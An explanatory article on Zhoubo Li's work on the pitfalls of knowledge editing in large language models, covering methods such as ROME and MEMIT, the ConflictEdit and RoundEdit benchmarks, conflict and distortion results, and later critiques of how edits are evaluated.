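# Zhoubo Li on the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models

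## How facts are edited in a language model, and what Li's group first found

Zhoubo Li is a researcher at Zhejiang University who works on knowledge editing, the practice of changing what a trained language model outputs about a chosen fact without retraining it. Li earlier worked on knowledge graphs, databases that hold facts as linked entries such as (Marie, husband, Pierre). The dblp bibliography page *Zhoubo Li* lists papers from 2022 on completing such graphs with a generative model and on DeepKE, a toolkit for extracting facts from text. Li was the fifth of eight authors on *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which compared the editing methods then in use. Li was first author on *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which examined the damage those methods do and appeared at the ICLR machine-learning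 conference in 2024. It reports that an earlier edit can persist after a later one that should have replaced it, and that an edit can corrupt correct answers it was not meant to change.

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and what it can state about the world depends on billions of numerical weights set during training. If a company changes its chief executive after training ends, or if the training text contained an error, the developer can retrain the model at great expense or try to alter the one fact. Researchers have worked on the cheaper option, called knowledge editing or model editing, since about 2020.

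### What counts as an edit

Li and colleagues write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, and an edit as

e = (s, r, o → o*)

An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the old object with a new one, o*. After the edit (Marie, husband, Pierre → Jacques), the model should answer "Jacques" instead of "Pierre" when asked who Marie's husband is.

The 2023 survey adds that every edit has a scope, the set of inputs whose answers should change. The edited model should give the new answer to inputs in the scope and respond to all others exactly as it did before. Much of the difficulty lies in deciding which inputs are in scope, because a question can depend on who Marie's husband is without containing the word "husband" or the name "Marie".

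### Methods that leave the weights alone and methods that change them

Some methods leave the original model unchanged. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022) introduced one called SERAC, which adds a cache of stored edits, a classifier that estimates whether a new question falls within the scope of any of them, and a separate "counterfactual" model. If the classifier finds a match, the counterfactual model answers with the best-matching edit as part of its input. Otherwise the original model answers.

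IKE does not use the extra models. It states the new fact in the prompt, so the edit is lost when the prompt is removed. It places worked demonstrations before the question, and *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes three kinds. "Copy" demonstrations state the new fact, "update" demonstrations rephrase it so that the model applies it to other wordings, and "retain" demonstrations give a similar fact that should not change.

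Li tested only methods that change the model's weights. The simplest is fine-tuning (FT), which adjusts one layer by gradient descent until the new answer becomes probable. MEND trains a second network to convert the fine-tuning gradient into a compact weight change. Training that network took more than seven hours in the survey's set-up, but MEND then made ten edits in about half a second. ROME computes one update to one layer for a single fact. MEMIT extends ROME to several layers and can write hundreds or thousands of facts in one batch.

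### How ROME writes a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, built ROME to test a hypothesis about where models store facts, not as a practical tool for large-scale updates. To find where to intervene, they ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded every internal activation. They ran it again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, which tends to stop the model from answering "Seattle". Then they repeated the noisy run, restored one activation at a time to its clean value, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back.

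The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of that effect ran through the layer's MLP, a feed-forward block that processes each token separately, and little of it through attention, which moves information between tokens.

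Meng and colleagues inferred that an MLP in the middle layers works like a lookup table, with the subject as the key and the stored information about it as the value. ROME writes a new entry into that table in three steps.

1. It computes a key k for the subject. It runs the subject's name through the model behind 50 short random prefixes and averages the activations at the name's last token.
2. It computes a value v for the new fact. It searches for an output vector that makes the model predict the new object, with a penalty if the vector also changes how the model completes the phrase "[subject] is a".
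3. It changes the layer's weight matrix W so that k retrieves v:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia, describes how keys are distributed in ordinary text. Multiplying Ŵ by k gives exactly v. The added term is a column vector times a row vector, which makes it a rank-one matrix and gives the method its full name, Rank-One Model Editing. For any other key k′, the layer's output shifts by Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀk′. This shift is close to zero when the two keys have little in common and larger when they overlap, so the design keeps interference small but doesn't rule it out. The formula also requires inverting a matrix, which can fail. On OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion weights, Yao and colleagues found that the matrix had no inverse, and ROME's success rate on its own edit prompts fell to between 22 and 37 percent.

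ROME never computes a key for the new object, so it stores the new fact under Marie and adds nothing under Jacques. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their edits are "directional" and that changing both a statement and its reversal takes two edits. Jacques Thibodeau (2022) tested the consequences in *But is it really in Rome*. After a ROME edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model placed the tower in Rome as long as the prompt named it. Given "The famous tower in Rome is called the", the model continued with "Colosseum" instead of "Eiffel Tower". Thibodeau also changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, and the model still gave French when the prompt identified her by a film instead of by name.

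MEMIT also depends on the subject in this way. FT and MEND instead compute their weight changes from the whole prompt. Li and colleagues use this contrast to explain why the four methods behave so differently when two edits concern the same fact.

### The four standard measures

Researchers usually score edits on four properties, including reliability, generalization and locality. Reliability is the share of edits that work on their own prompt, such as "Who is Marie's husband?" Generalization is the share that work on rephrasings of that prompt, such as "To whom is Marie married?" Locality is the share of unrelated questions, such as "Who wrote Hamlet?", that the edited model answers the same way as the unedited one.

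Yao and colleagues added portability as a measure in the survey because they thought rephrased questions were too easy a test. Portability measures whether the edited model can work out the consequences of the new fact. The model might be asked the reversed question, "Who is Jacques's wife?", or one that takes a single step of inference, such as "In which city was Marie's husband born?" Another test replaces the subject's name with an alias.

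Three of the four measures are accuracies. Each is the average of 1{argmax_y f_e(y | x) = y_x} over a different set of prompts x, where f_e is the edited model and y_x is the desired answer to x. The fourth, locality, is the average of 1{f_e(x) = f(x)}, where f is the unedited model, so it measures how often the two models agree, whether or not their answers are correct.

The survey used only one-step questions whose second fact the model could already supply, because a wrong answer might otherwise just mean that the model never had that fact. In one example, the edit changes the university that Watts Humphrey attended from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, and the question asks which city Humphrey lived in as a student. The answer should change from Dublin to Ann Arbor.

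### What the 2023 survey measured

The survey's main comparison used GPT-J, a six-billion-weight model from 2021, so the scores are dated, but they still show where editing had problems. The first three columns below come from CounterFact, a collection of false statements that Meng and colleagues compiled so that a model could not already hold the "new" fact. The reversed and one-step questions extend a second dataset, ZsRE. For the last column, the testers placed the edited fact in front of an unrelated question and checked whether the answer stayed the same. All scores are out of 100.

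| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Reversed relation | One-step inference | Locality, edited fact placed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT | 99.90 | 97.53 | 1.02 | 8.05 | 1.34 | 9.48 |
| MEND | 73.80 | 74.20 | 93.75 | 0.00 | 11.34 | 32.96 |
| ROME | 99.80 | 86.63 | 93.61 | 46.42 | 50.91 | 50.35 |
| MEMIT | 99.90 | 73.13 | 97.17 | 47.67 | 52.74 | 60.47 |
| SERAC | 99.78 | 99.41 | 98.89 | 1.30 | 5.53 | 39.18 |
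| IKE | 99.61 | 72.67 | 35.57 | 92.96 | 55.38 | 66.04 |

ROME scores high on the three older measures. But it misses more than half of the reversed questions and about half of the one-step inferences, and its locality drops from 93.61 to 50.35 when the edited fact is placed before the question. SERAC is close to perfect on the older measures but almost never carries an edit over to the fact's consequences.

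IKE's score of 92.96 on reversed relations makes sense because IKE puts the new fact in the prompt, where the model can use it in either direction. This also lowers its locality, because the same prompt precedes questions unrelated to the edit.

Most evaluations at the time also undid each edit before making the next. In practice, a model's maintainers would keep earlier edits, so the survey also tested sequential editing, in which edits accumulate. ROME remained accurate through 10 edits but had degraded by 100. MEMIT declined less steeply, while MEND had already lost much of its accuracy at 10. The accuracy of SERAC, which doesn't change the model's weights, stayed roughly constant.

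### What has happened to these scores since

Yunzhi Yao, one of the survey's first authors, no longer takes high benchmark scores as a sign that editing works in practice. Yao, Chen and colleagues wrote an undated progress report after AlphaEdit appeared, a newer weight-changing method designed to keep edits from disturbing preserved knowledge. AlphaEdit reached 91.13 percent on paraphrased questions after sequential edits to Llama3-8B, but they judge what edited models generate in real use "unsatisfactory". They write that a model edited to name a new chief executive may answer the direct question correctly but revert to the old name when the same fact comes up in a story.

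In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 19,249 questions from three widely used question-answering datasets and selected the ones a model got wrong. They edited in the right answers one at a time and let the edited model answer freely. The edits succeeded 38.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 96.8 percent in earlier reports. On Llama-2-7b-chat, ROME edits succeeded 58.5 percent of the time and MEND edits 33.3 percent.

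The drop came mostly from the change in scoring, not from harder questions. When Yang and colleagues rescored the old benchmarks in the same way, average reliability fell from 96.5 to 55.7 percent on CounterFact and from 95.6 to 43.8 percent on ZsRE. Earlier work, including the 2023 survey, relied on teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds the model the correct preceding tokens at each step of the answer, whatever the model predicted, so an early mistake cannot affect the rest. The test also stops at the length of the correct answer, so it ignores anything the model would have added.

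Of these two aids, the fixed length helped ROME more. In a controlled test on Llama-3-8B, making the model continue from its own tokens lowered ROME's reliability only from 98.5 to 96.7 percent. Letting it run until it stopped on its own, with another model judging the answers, lowered the score from 95.4 to 47.8 percent. One edited model, asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another correctly answered April 1st, then added that the day "ends at noon on April 2nd". Some of the lost reliability therefore comes from answers that contain the edited fact but don't end cleanly. This is a milder fault than never having stored the fact, but a developer could hardly release a model that has it.

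The results for sequential editing were clearly poor. After 1,000 edits, with free generation, ROME's reliability was 0.1 percent on each of three models, MEMIT's was at most 0.2 percent, and MEND's was zero on the two models it could be run on. A variant of fine-tuning averaged 40.5 percent reliability, but its locality was 20 percent at best and under 1 percent on Llama-3-8B.

More recent methods have improved on this but have not closed the gap. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) scored all four measures under free generation. AlphaEdit stayed stable over a long run of edits to Llama-3.1-8B, scoring 69.49 for reliability and 55.50 for generalization, but only 8.38 for locality and 8.58 for portability. SCR, a simple baseline that retrieves stored facts and supplies them as context, beat every weight-changing method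 they tried, though it answered more slowly. This is consistent with IKE's earlier results on GPT-J.

The locality score evidently measures agreement with a reference answer rather than the share of answers an edit leaves unchanged. Another model in the same study, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, scored only 15.50 before any edit, when a count of unchanged answers would have given 100. Editing that model with AlphaEdit lowered its score to 8.00, a drop of about half.

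Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, found the same weakness across the field. They tested an unedited Llama-3-8B on 2,000 of ZsRE's locality questions, and its answers matched the reference answers only about a third of the time. On the remaining questions, it still scored 37.6 percent under teacher forcing, because teacher forcing supplies the first words of the reference answer, which often make the next ones easy to guess. Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model's output probabilities before and after an edit, which requires no reference answer.

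Researchers have only partly changed how they evaluate edits. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (September 2026) treats free generation as a core measure and cites Yang and colleagues as the reason. *KLOD* (August 2026) still scores its edits with teacher forcing.

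## Knowledge conflict: when a later edit fails to replace an earlier one

Two edits can each succeed on their own prompts and still contradict each other. Li and colleagues call it a knowledge conflict when an earlier edit persists after a later, logically connected edit that should have replaced it. They tested two ways this can happen.

In a reverse edit, the two edits reach the same fact from opposite ends. One changes Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, and the next changes Jacques's wife from Marie to Maurice:

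e₁ = (s₁, r₁, o₁ → o₂)
e₂ = (o₂, r₂, s₁ → s₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are inverse relations, such as "husband" and "wife". After e₂, the new fact k_n (Maurice's husband is Jacques) should have replaced the old fact k_o (Marie's husband is Jacques) in the model.

A composite edit consists of two edits with different subjects, linked by a tied fact. For example, the first edit changes the language of Hamlet from English to French, and the second changes the language Shakespeare wrote in from French to German. The tied fact k_f, which is part of neither edit, is that Hamlet is a notable work of Shakespeare. Li and colleagues add a logical rule that authors write in the language of their notable works, so the model should answer "German" when asked what language Hamlet is in.

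For comparison they also ran coverage edits, which change the same fact twice, for instance by giving Marie one new husband and then another.

### Building ConflictEdit

The test pairs form a dataset called ConflictEdit. Li and colleagues selected logical rules by hand and searched Wikidata, a public database of linked facts, for combinations that fit them. The search returned about 50,000 combinations per rule on average. They sampled 2,500 reverse pairs and 2,500 composite pairs from these, and drew the new objects from other entities that fit the same relation.

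Li and colleagues ran the tests on GPT2-XL and GPT-J. A composite pair makes sense only if the model already stores the tied fact, so they prompted each unedited model for that fact and kept the pairs for which it answered correctly. GPT2-XL produced fewer of these facts than GPT-J, which left only 2,000 composite pairs for its tests.

### Scoring a conflict

The main measure is the Conflict Score, the share of pairs for which the model ends up giving the new fact a higher probability than the old one. For a single pair it is

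CS = 1{p′(k_n) > p′(k_o)}

where p′ is the probability after both edits that the model completes a prompt with the right object. The score has two modes, which differ in how they test the new fact. Explicit mode uses the second edit's own prompt, so it compares the probability of "Maurice" as Jacques's wife with that of "Jacques" as Marie's husband. Implicit mode uses a consequence that nobody wrote into the model, in this case "Jacques" as Maurice's husband. For the composite example, explicit mode asks about Shakespeare's language and implicit mode about Hamlet's.

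Conflict Magnitude measures how much of the old fact the second edit removed:

CM = (p_m(k_o) − p′(k_o)) / p_m(k_o)

where p_m is the probability after the first edit only. Tied Fact Damage is the same fraction with k_f in place of k_o. It therefore leaves out any harm the first edit did to the tied fact.

As an invented example of how to read the magnitude, suppose the first edit gives "Jacques" a probability of 0.90 as Marie's husband. If the second edit lowers this to 0.09, the magnitude is 0.81/0.90, or 90 percent. If the probability only falls to 0.8995, the magnitude is 0.06 percent and the old fact is almost unchanged. If it rises to 0.91, the magnitude is −1.1 percent because the second edit slightly strengthened the fact it should have removed.

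### Results on GPT-J

All figures are percentages. High values are good except in the last row.

| Measure | FT | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage: score | 100.0 | 95.88 | 99.80 | 99.64 |
| Coverage: magnitude | 99.90 | 82.41 | 94.25 | 88.91 |
| Reverse: explicit score | 99.60 | 88.92 | 56.84 | 55.16 |
| Reverse: implicit score | 4.16 | 6.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Reverse: magnitude | 97.20 | 60.72 | 0.06 | −1.18 |
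| Composite: explicit score | 96.68 | 83.04 | 77.60 | 75.48 |
| Composite: implicit score | 88.92 | 73.52 | 29.24 | 49.28 |
| Composite: magnitude | 88.98 | 63.99 | 39.27 | 28.78 |
| Composite: tied fact damage | 89.97 | 42.95 | 81.02 | 64.51 |

ROME reliably replaces its own edits when both concern Marie's husband. When the second edit concerns Jacques's wife instead, the old fact's probability stays almost exactly the same. ROME and MEMIT store an edit under its subject, so the second edit is stored under Jacques and doesn't change what the first stored under Marie. The implicit scores are zero for the same reason. "Jacques" is still a probable answer for Marie's husband, and no edit has stored anything under Maurice. The explicit scores are close to chance, as one would expect if both edits have high probability and the comparison depends on which is slightly higher. GPT2-XL showed the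 same pattern, with magnitudes of −0.65 for ROME and −1.60 for MEMIT.

Fine-tuning (FT) removes the old fact but rarely supplies the new one, with an implicit score of 4.16. Li and colleagues credit the removal to FT's use of the whole prompt, but it looks like general destruction of the model's knowledge. They put no limit on how far FT could move the weights, and on composite pairs it erased the tied fact (89.97) as thoroughly as the fact it was supposed to erase (88.98).

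MEND was more selective. Li and colleagues write that MEND retains the old fact in reverse edits, but their table shows that it removes about 60 percent of the fact's probability on both models. They also trained MEND on ConflictEdit itself, which may have helped it.

The damage to tied facts is the more surprising result, since nobody edited them. For ROME, the likely cause is again the subject. In the Hamlet example, the tied fact and the second edit are both about Shakespeare, so ROME rewrites the entry from which the model retrieves his works. The ranking was different on GPT2-XL, where MEMIT did the least damage (24.63) and MEND did 72.09. But MEMIT's edits to that model were generally weak, with a success rate of 79.24 percent for single edits, so its low damage is little evidence in its favor.

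### Is this only the reversal curse?

Language models trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question that requires "B is A", a weakness known as the reversal curse. Li and colleagues suggest that it may cause the ROME and MEMIT failures. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023), published the same month as their paper, tested edited facts with reversed questions and found serious deficiencies in most methods. ROME's failure on reverse edits follows almost directly from a limitation that Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged.

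Li's experiment also shows how the reversal curse affects a model that someone maintains over time. An edit that doesn't carry over to its reversal is incomplete. If a second edit then changes the same fact from the reverse direction, the model holds two incompatible edits, and testing the latest edit on its own prompt would not reveal the conflict. The composite failures don't involve reversals, so the reversal curse cannot account for them.

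Later research supports the idea that models store the two directions of a fact in separate places. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied training methods that enable models to answer reversed questions correctly. The methods worked only when training made the model predict the fact in both directions, and the models' internal representations were consistent with two distinct entries for each fact.

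The result of an edit depends on the model as well as the editing method. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) compared small models that suffered from the reversal curse with others that did not. The unaffected models encoded each relation as something like a matrix between subject and object, which can be used in both directions. When fine-tuning changed who someone's husband was in these models, the reversed fact, who that man's wife was, changed too.

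### Does the composite test have one right answer?

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) treat editing as a form of belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. In the classical theory, an agent that finds a contradiction gives up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value. Philosophers have proposed many standards for choosing those beliefs but have not agreed on one.

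The composite test has a problem because a conflict between edits can be resolved in more than one way. Suppose a reasoner believes that Hamlet is in French and then learns that Shakespeare wrote in German. It could conclude that Hamlet is in German, that Shakespeare didn't write Hamlet, or that Shakespeare wrote in two languages. ConflictEdit accepts only the first conclusion and counts doubt about the authorship as damage.

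A sample case from the dataset is harder to defend because it relies on the rule that a person's father is their mother's spouse. One edit gives Mary Leakey a new spouse, and the next makes Andres Ehin the father of her son Philip. The expected answer is that Ehin is Leakey's spouse, but people can have children without being married to each other. Newer tests have the same weakness. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) uses a rule that people have the same citizenship as their spouse, so editing Valerie Hobson's citizenship should also change her husband's.

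The edit that made Hamlet French was an instruction, and the method has no information about whether the developer wanted to revoke it. This weakens the argument that the latest instruction should take priority and that Hamlet's authorship should stay fixed because nobody gave an instruction about it. Hase and colleagues list the lack of context for edits among their 12 open problems, since an edit consists of only a prompt and an answer, without a source or supporting evidence.

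The objection weakens the composite scores more than the reverse ones. If Jacques's wife is no longer Marie, then Marie's husband cannot still be Jacques. Marie may now be married to Pierre or to nobody, but Conflict Magnitude does not require knowing which.

The objection also does not show that the methods were revising beliefs sensibly. ROME's composite results do resemble the repair that ConflictEdit rejects, since the tied fact lost far more probability than the old one. But Hase and colleagues doubt that a few steps of optimisation on one prompt would revise beliefs rationally, because nothing in a model's training teaches it how to do so. They also tested editing in a setting where the right answers were known, by training a language model from scratch on sentences about a partly invented world. In that world, for example, a person's place of education made certain occupations more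 likely. A Bayesian model fitted to the same sentences gave the exact probability each related fact should have after an edit, and the edited language model's probabilities consistently diverged from these. Edits therefore fail to carry over to related facts even when the correct result is not in dispute.

### OneEdit: checking a graph before editing

Hase and colleagues also ask whether a language model is more like an agent or a database. If it is a database, its developers are responsible for keeping it consistent. Li and colleagues had made a related proposal, to use logical rules or a knowledge graph to detect conflicts. Zhang, Xi and colleagues built such a system in *OneEdit* (2024). Several of them had worked with Li on the earlier paper, but Li was not involved in *OneEdit*.

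OneEdit keeps a graph of facts alongside the language model and processes each request in four steps.

1. A small language model converts the user's sentence into a triple.
2. The system looks up the subject and relation in the graph. If it finds a different object there, it subtracts the stored weight change of the earlier edit and deletes the old entry. If it finds the same object, it leaves the model alone.
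3. If the relation has an inverse, the system constructs the reversed triple and checks that as well.
4. It edits both directions into the model and stores the new weight changes in case it has to remove them later.

In the running example, the first edit would also record that Jacques's wife is Marie. The second edit then contradicts an entry in the graph, so the system rolls back the outdated record of the marriage.

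Zhang and colleagues simulated two users who edited the same fact in GPT-J one after the other. After edits with MEMIT alone, the model answered 15.6 percent of the reversed questions correctly. When OneEdit managed MEMIT's edits, the model answered 84.9 percent correctly and locality rose from 42.1 to 98.9 percent, but reliability fell from 99.8 to 83.3 percent. Zhang and colleagues attribute OneEdit's remaining weaknesses mainly to gaps in its knowledge graph and errors in converting sentences into triples.

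The gain on reversed questions may be smaller than it looks. With three users, MEMIT alone scored 54.4 percent and OneEdit 85.6 percent. But OneEdit also writes the reversed fact into the model directly, so this measure shows only that the second edit worked and is no evidence that the model inferred anything. The graphs were small, built from about 500 entities in two domains, American politicians and academics. Although OneEdit uses logical rules to add related facts, it checks only for coverage and reverse conflicts and has no procedure for the Hamlet case.

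Subtracting an old edit can also disturb later edits whose keys overlap with it, because ROME computes each edit from weights that already include all the earlier ones. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) tested a different way to remove selected edits from the weights. On GPT2-XL with ROME edits, the model returned to its original answers for 96 percent of the reversed edits, but it kept the same answer for only 74 percent of the edits that were supposed to remain. Mistral-7B kept the same answer for 90 percent of the edits that were supposed to remain.

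Edits are easier to undo when each has its own removable part. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026) gives every edit a key that activates it. In the reported examples, deleting an edit's key restored the model's original answer, and the other edits still worked.

### Predicting and spreading an edit's consequences

Researchers now study such conflicts as part of a wider problem called ripple effects, the changes an edit causes in other facts, some desirable and some damaging. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured both kinds in GPT-J on RippleEdits, a benchmark that pairs each edit with facts that should change and facts that should not. Averaged over five methods, the edits changed 62.5 percent of the facts that should have changed and disturbed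 64.7 percent of the facts that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit, which is meant to protect existing knowledge, disturbed the most, at 71.2 percent.

Huang and colleagues found that an edit spreads more easily to related facts that the model represents similarly to the edited one, at least up to a point, but the same similarity also exposes facts that should be left alone to unwanted changes. Their method, JNO, therefore plans the edit, its consequences and the facts to protect together before changing any weights. It rejects the edit if the plan fails to produce the intended answers. On Llama 3, it rejected 3.7 percent of requests, and its reliability was 96.2 percent, compared with 99.2 percent for AlphaEdit. However, it beat the best competing method by at least 7 percent on every measure of spread and preservation.

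JNO uses logical rules to decide which facts should change, as Li had suggested for detecting conflicts, so it has the difficulty that Hase and colleagues describe. In an audit, about 90 percent of the related facts in its lists were valid.

In *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) try to predict which facts an edit will disturb. Their score, CLARE, is the cosine similarity between the model's internal states for two facts, taken from one middle layer at the end of each subject's name. Across three models and five editing methods, its rank correlation with the changes they observed after editing was between about 0.70 and 0.92, though their layer-by-layer analysis gives lower figures for Llama 3, between 0.62 and 0.71. An edit often affects facts about other subjects. In GPT-J, for example, the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen was strongly entangled with 1,257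 others in a collection of 11,427.

Such a score would help a developer decide which facts to protect or retest, but it would not detect a reverse conflict. CLARE measures whether two facts overlap inside the model, and ROME's problem with Marie and Jacques is that the two entries overlap too little for one edit to affect the other. A low score would correctly predict that the old fact will survive, but it would not show that the edit should have replaced it.

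Supplying new facts in the prompt can work much better than training them into the weights, at least for some models. In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models up-to-date facts and then asked questions that took several steps of reasoning. On questions drawn from Wikidata, they counted an answer only if it was correct and the reasoning agreed with every fact it needed. Qwen-3 with 1.7 billion weights scored 4.5 percent without help and 83.6 percent with the missing facts in its prompt, but only 22.2 percent when the prompt combined the missing facts for 500 questions. The largest Llama 3.2 model they tested barely improved, from 12.5 to 13.1 percent. Fine-tuning Qwen-3 on the facts for each question raised its score only to 4.8 percent. They did not test ROME or similar methods.

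## Knowledge distortion: what an edit does to the facts around it

A knowledge conflict requires two edits that contradict each other, but the second problem, knowledge distortion, can appear even when a developer makes one edit and then reverses it.

Knowledge distortion shows up most clearly in questions with several correct answers. The Israeli writer Uri Avnery received the Sokolov Award, the Right Livelihood Award and at least three other prizes, so a model asked to name one could correctly give any of them. But an edit targets a single object and raises its probability. Li and colleagues asked what happens to the other correct answers.

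### The round-edit test

A single edit is hard to judge this way because the model is supposed to change. Li and colleagues therefore replace a correct answer o₁ with a wrong one, o*, and then put it back:

e₁ = (s, r, o₁ → o*)
e₂ = (s, r, o* → o₁)

In Avnery's case, the first edit replaces the Sokolov Award with "Hero of the Mongolian People's Republic" and the second restores it. If editing did no lasting harm, the model should assign each of the other four prizes at least as high a probability as it did before the first edit.

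The test questions form a dataset called RoundEdit, built from Wikidata relations that allow several objects and divided into two splits of 2,500 items each. In the Easy split, the other correct answers are close in meaning to the edited one. For example, the answers to where James J. Lovelace was educated include the United States Military Academy and the Naval War College. The Hard split, which includes Avnery's prizes, has answers that are further from the edited one in meaning. Li and colleagues expected an edit to make similar answers more likely along with its target, so that edits in the Easy split would do less damage.

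They use three measures.

- **Distortion** compares the model's probabilities for the correct answers before the first edit and after the second. It rescales each set to add up to one, then takes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions lie from their average. The result is zero if they are identical and largest if they have no answers in common.
- **Ignore Rate** is the share of correct answers, leaving out o₁, that have a lower probability after the round trip than before it.
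- **Failure Rate** is the share of questions with an Ignore Rate above 50 percent.

Because of the rescaling, Distortion measures only changes in the answers' relative shares. If every correct answer lost half its probability, Distortion would be zero and the Ignore Rate would be 100 percent.

### Results on GPT-J

Success is the average success rate of the edits themselves. Lower values are better in the other rows. MLE is a remedy explained below.

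| Measure | FT | MEND | ROME | MEMIT | MEMIT + MLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: success | 99.96 | 99.44 | 99.66 | 99.52 | 93.96 |
| Easy: Distortion | 9.59 | 8.55 | 6.91 | 6.44 | 2.11 |
| Easy: Ignore Rate | 96.43 | 90.96 | 67.35 | 56.91 | 2.48 |
| Easy: Failure Rate | 96.56 | 90.68 | 65.56 | 53.52 | 0.80 |
| Hard: success | 100.0 | 99.12 | 99.80 | 99.72 | 80.34 |
| Hard: Distortion | 16.12 | 14.35 | 13.95 | 13.50 | 2.72 |
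| Hard: Ignore Rate | 97.48 | 87.64 | 78.98 | 72.03 | 3.84 |
| Hard: Failure Rate | 97.32 | 86.56 | 77.60 | 70.44 | 1.12 |

After the round trip, ROME had lowered the probability of 67.35 percent of the other correct answers on Easy and 78.98 percent on Hard. Fine-tuning (FT) had lowered the probability of over 96 percent of them on both. FT and MEND removed outdated facts better than ROME and MEMIT in the reverse edits, but here they do more harm.

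ROME and MEMIT also do clearly better on Easy than on Hard, while FT and MEND score about the same on both. Li and colleagues conclude that an edit made with ROME or MEMIT also affects answers with related meanings, so restoring one military college as an answer helps restore the others.

### Writing several correct answers at once

Li and colleagues propose Multi-Label Edit (MLE), which uses MEMIT's ability to write many facts in one batch. It writes three of Avnery's prizes together instead of restoring only the Sokolov Award. This cut MEMIT's Ignore Rate to 2.48 percent on Easy and 3.84 percent on Hard, but editing success on Hard fell from 99.72 to 80.34 percent. On the smaller GPT2-XL, it fell only from 88.12 to 86.64 percent.

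The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because MLE needs the correct answers in advance, and Li and colleagues took them from the same knowledge-graph data that provides the test's answers. If a question has five correct answers, MLE has written three of them directly into the model before the test measures whether the correct answers kept their probability. A developer with a complete list of Avnery's prizes could use MLE to protect them, but MLE doesn't protect facts that nobody listed.

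When the Ignore Rate is as low as 2.48 percent, nearly all the other correct answers have become more probable than they were before any editing. This may well be welcome, but it means the model has changed further rather than returned to its original state.

### How much of this is damage?

The Ignore Rate counts any drop in an answer's probability, however small, so a drop from 0.0400 to 0.0399 counts the same as a drop to zero. If editing moved each answer's probability slightly up or down at random, the rate would be about 50 percent, and MEMIT's score on Easy is not much worse than that.

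Some of the fall is also arithmetic. The probabilities of competing answers cannot add up to more than one, so an edit that makes the Sokolov Award very likely leaves less for the other prizes. The unedited model may have given that award only a modest probability, in which case the second edit raises it above its original level. Li and colleagues do not report a control that writes the Sokolov Award into an untouched model with a single edit. If the other prizes fell just as often in that control, the earlier edit to a wrong answer would not be the cause.

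A later test of IKE, which edits through the prompt, supports this doubt. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares new runs of IKE and SERAC with Li's GPT-J results for the Hard split. IKE's Ignore Rate was 73.53 percent, slightly above MEMIT's, although IKE changes no weights. A high Ignore Rate therefore doesn't show that an edit has harmed the model's stored knowledge. The Ignore Rate and Distortion can also disagree sharply. SERAC, which leaves the original weights alone too, had an Ignore Rate of 99.62 percent but a Distortion of only 3.78.

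Li and colleagues show that a second edit does not undo the first. They describe the damage as irreversible, but that is too broad, because a developer can reload saved weights or subtract a stored weight change, as OneEdit does. The finding matters most to someone who has kept neither, or who wants to reverse one edit out of hundreds.

### Does the damage reach the whole model?

RoundEdit measures only answers to the edited question. Hsueh and colleagues also tested GPT-J on question answering, sentiment analysis, reasoning and summarisation after 10 to 40 edits. Its scores fell after 10 edits with ROME and after 10 to 20 with MEND, but held steady through 40 with MEMIT. SERAC and GRACE, which both store edits outside the original weights, did not lower its scores.

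Ren and colleagues ran much longer sequences on newer models and let the models answer freely. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the methods broke down at very different points. The figures are reliability percentages.

| Edits so far | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 500 | 1,000 | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ROME | 80 | 73 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 79 | 74 | 73 | 75 | 71 | 0 | 0 |
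| AlphaEdit | 83 | 83 | 83 | 83 | 80 | 74 | 69 |

MEMIT's record is a warning about short tests. It looked stable for 500 edits and had failed completely by 1,000.

The collapse extended beyond edited facts to mathematical reasoning. Ren and colleagues also edited a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. Its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 53.47 percent to 50.73 percent after 10 ROME edits, and to zero after 100. With MEND, it fell to zero within 10 edits.

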